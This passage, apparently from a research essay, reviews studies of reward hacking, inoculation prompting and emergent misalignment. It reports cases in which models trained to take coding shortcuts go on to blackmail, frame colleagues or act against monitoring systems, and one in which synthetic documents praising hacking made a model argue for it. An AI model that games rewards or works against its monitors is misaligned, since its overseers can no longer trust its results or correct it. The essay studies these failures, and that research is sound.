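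A direct test would train two models, one with a sentence saying that the shortcut is acceptable and the other with the same sentence plus the word "not". If the effect depends on the wording, both sentences should limit misconduct equally well after researchers remove them, whereas if it depends on how the model understands the behaviour, only the sentence giving permission should do so. The researchers could then put each sentence back and test whether the models frame a colleague, which neither sentence allows.

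### Is reward training different?

Most of the evidence for the wording interpretation comes from imitation training, where the examples often contain behaviour that the model would not have produced itself. In reward training, the model learns from its own outputs, which already reflect how it understood the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this condition by having GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and then training it on them. Misaligned answers to other questions disappeared under prompts that resembled the training prompt or meant the opposite. Under the exact training prompt, the rate was 11.6 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's wrong answers. But one of the other models they tested did not benefit from training on its own answers.

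Mallen, who worked with Wichers and colleagues, also notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reward training, while imitation training needed prompts that described the particular misbehaviour. This fits the idea that a model trained on reward can apply a broad permission to whatever shortcut it finds, whereas a model that imitates examples has to connect the permission with behaviour that someone else chose.

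Inoculation prompting is less reliable at preventing the hacking itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained by reward with an inoculation prompt still hacked between 23 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the system prompt used in testing. Without a remedy, the rate was 49.8 per cent under the training prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also cites work in which the technique only partly protected against reward hacking. It notes that Anthropic has reported using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These hacking rates are consistent with the results on wider misconduct, since a model can keep hacking without going on to blackmail.

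### When the model says that the shortcut is fine

A permission in the prompt applies only while that prompt is in use. Jose and Stastny also tried to change the Llama model's standing view of reward hacking before reward training, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, continued to do so when challenged in debate, and evaluated its own hacks more favourably than the original model did.

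If the model's stated view determined what reward taught it, this should have worked like the permission. Instead, misconduct increased even more. The four runs that learned to hack after reading the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. By chance, the four highest scores would all fall in the first group less than 1 per cent of the time (in one of the 126 possible groupings). Part of the difference was there before the reward training, because the documents alone made the model more likely to act against the monitoring system, but the reward training then increased misconduct substantially.

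Similar documents did shape later learning when they had no existing association to overcome. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents that then learned to hack gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking made a real difference alone.

Jose and Stastny conclude that pretraining links reward hacking with misconduct, and that their documents could add a new link but not break the existing one. They suspect the documents strengthened it. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a developer with far more documents might be able to break the link. Still, the result shows that asking a model whether something is wrong can be a poor way to predict what the model will learn from being rewarded for it.

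### What kind of grasp is this?

Rewarding a programming shortcut can increase blackmail only if the network already represents the two as having something in common. Permitting the shortcut can prevent this only if the network also represents permitted and forbidden shortcuts differently. These effects require more than the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. They also support the middle sense of a grasp of correctness, internal information, more directly than a probe can, because the information seems to affect what training does, while a probe shows only that it is present.

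The information may be about something broader than wrongness, such as whether a response departs from what a normal assistant would say. Such departures usually go with misconduct, much as length usually goes with quality. Tan and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt reduced that misalignment too.

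The results give little support to the strongest sense, normative understanding. After reading the documents, Jose and Stastny's model could defend its favourable view of hacking in an argument, which is part of what Schlangen expects of someone who participates in a norm, but a different standard shaped its learning. The model may still have had such understanding, since people's habits can also lag behind their considered opinions, but its ability to argue for a standard is not good evidence that it held that standard.

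The model did not need this prior association to learn from the reward. Jose and Stastny's hacking models used shortcuts nearly every time by the end of training, with or without the documents. The association affected what else they learned. In OpenAI's early work, a robot learned to only appear to grasp an object, even though it had no pretraining that could have linked this trick with deception.
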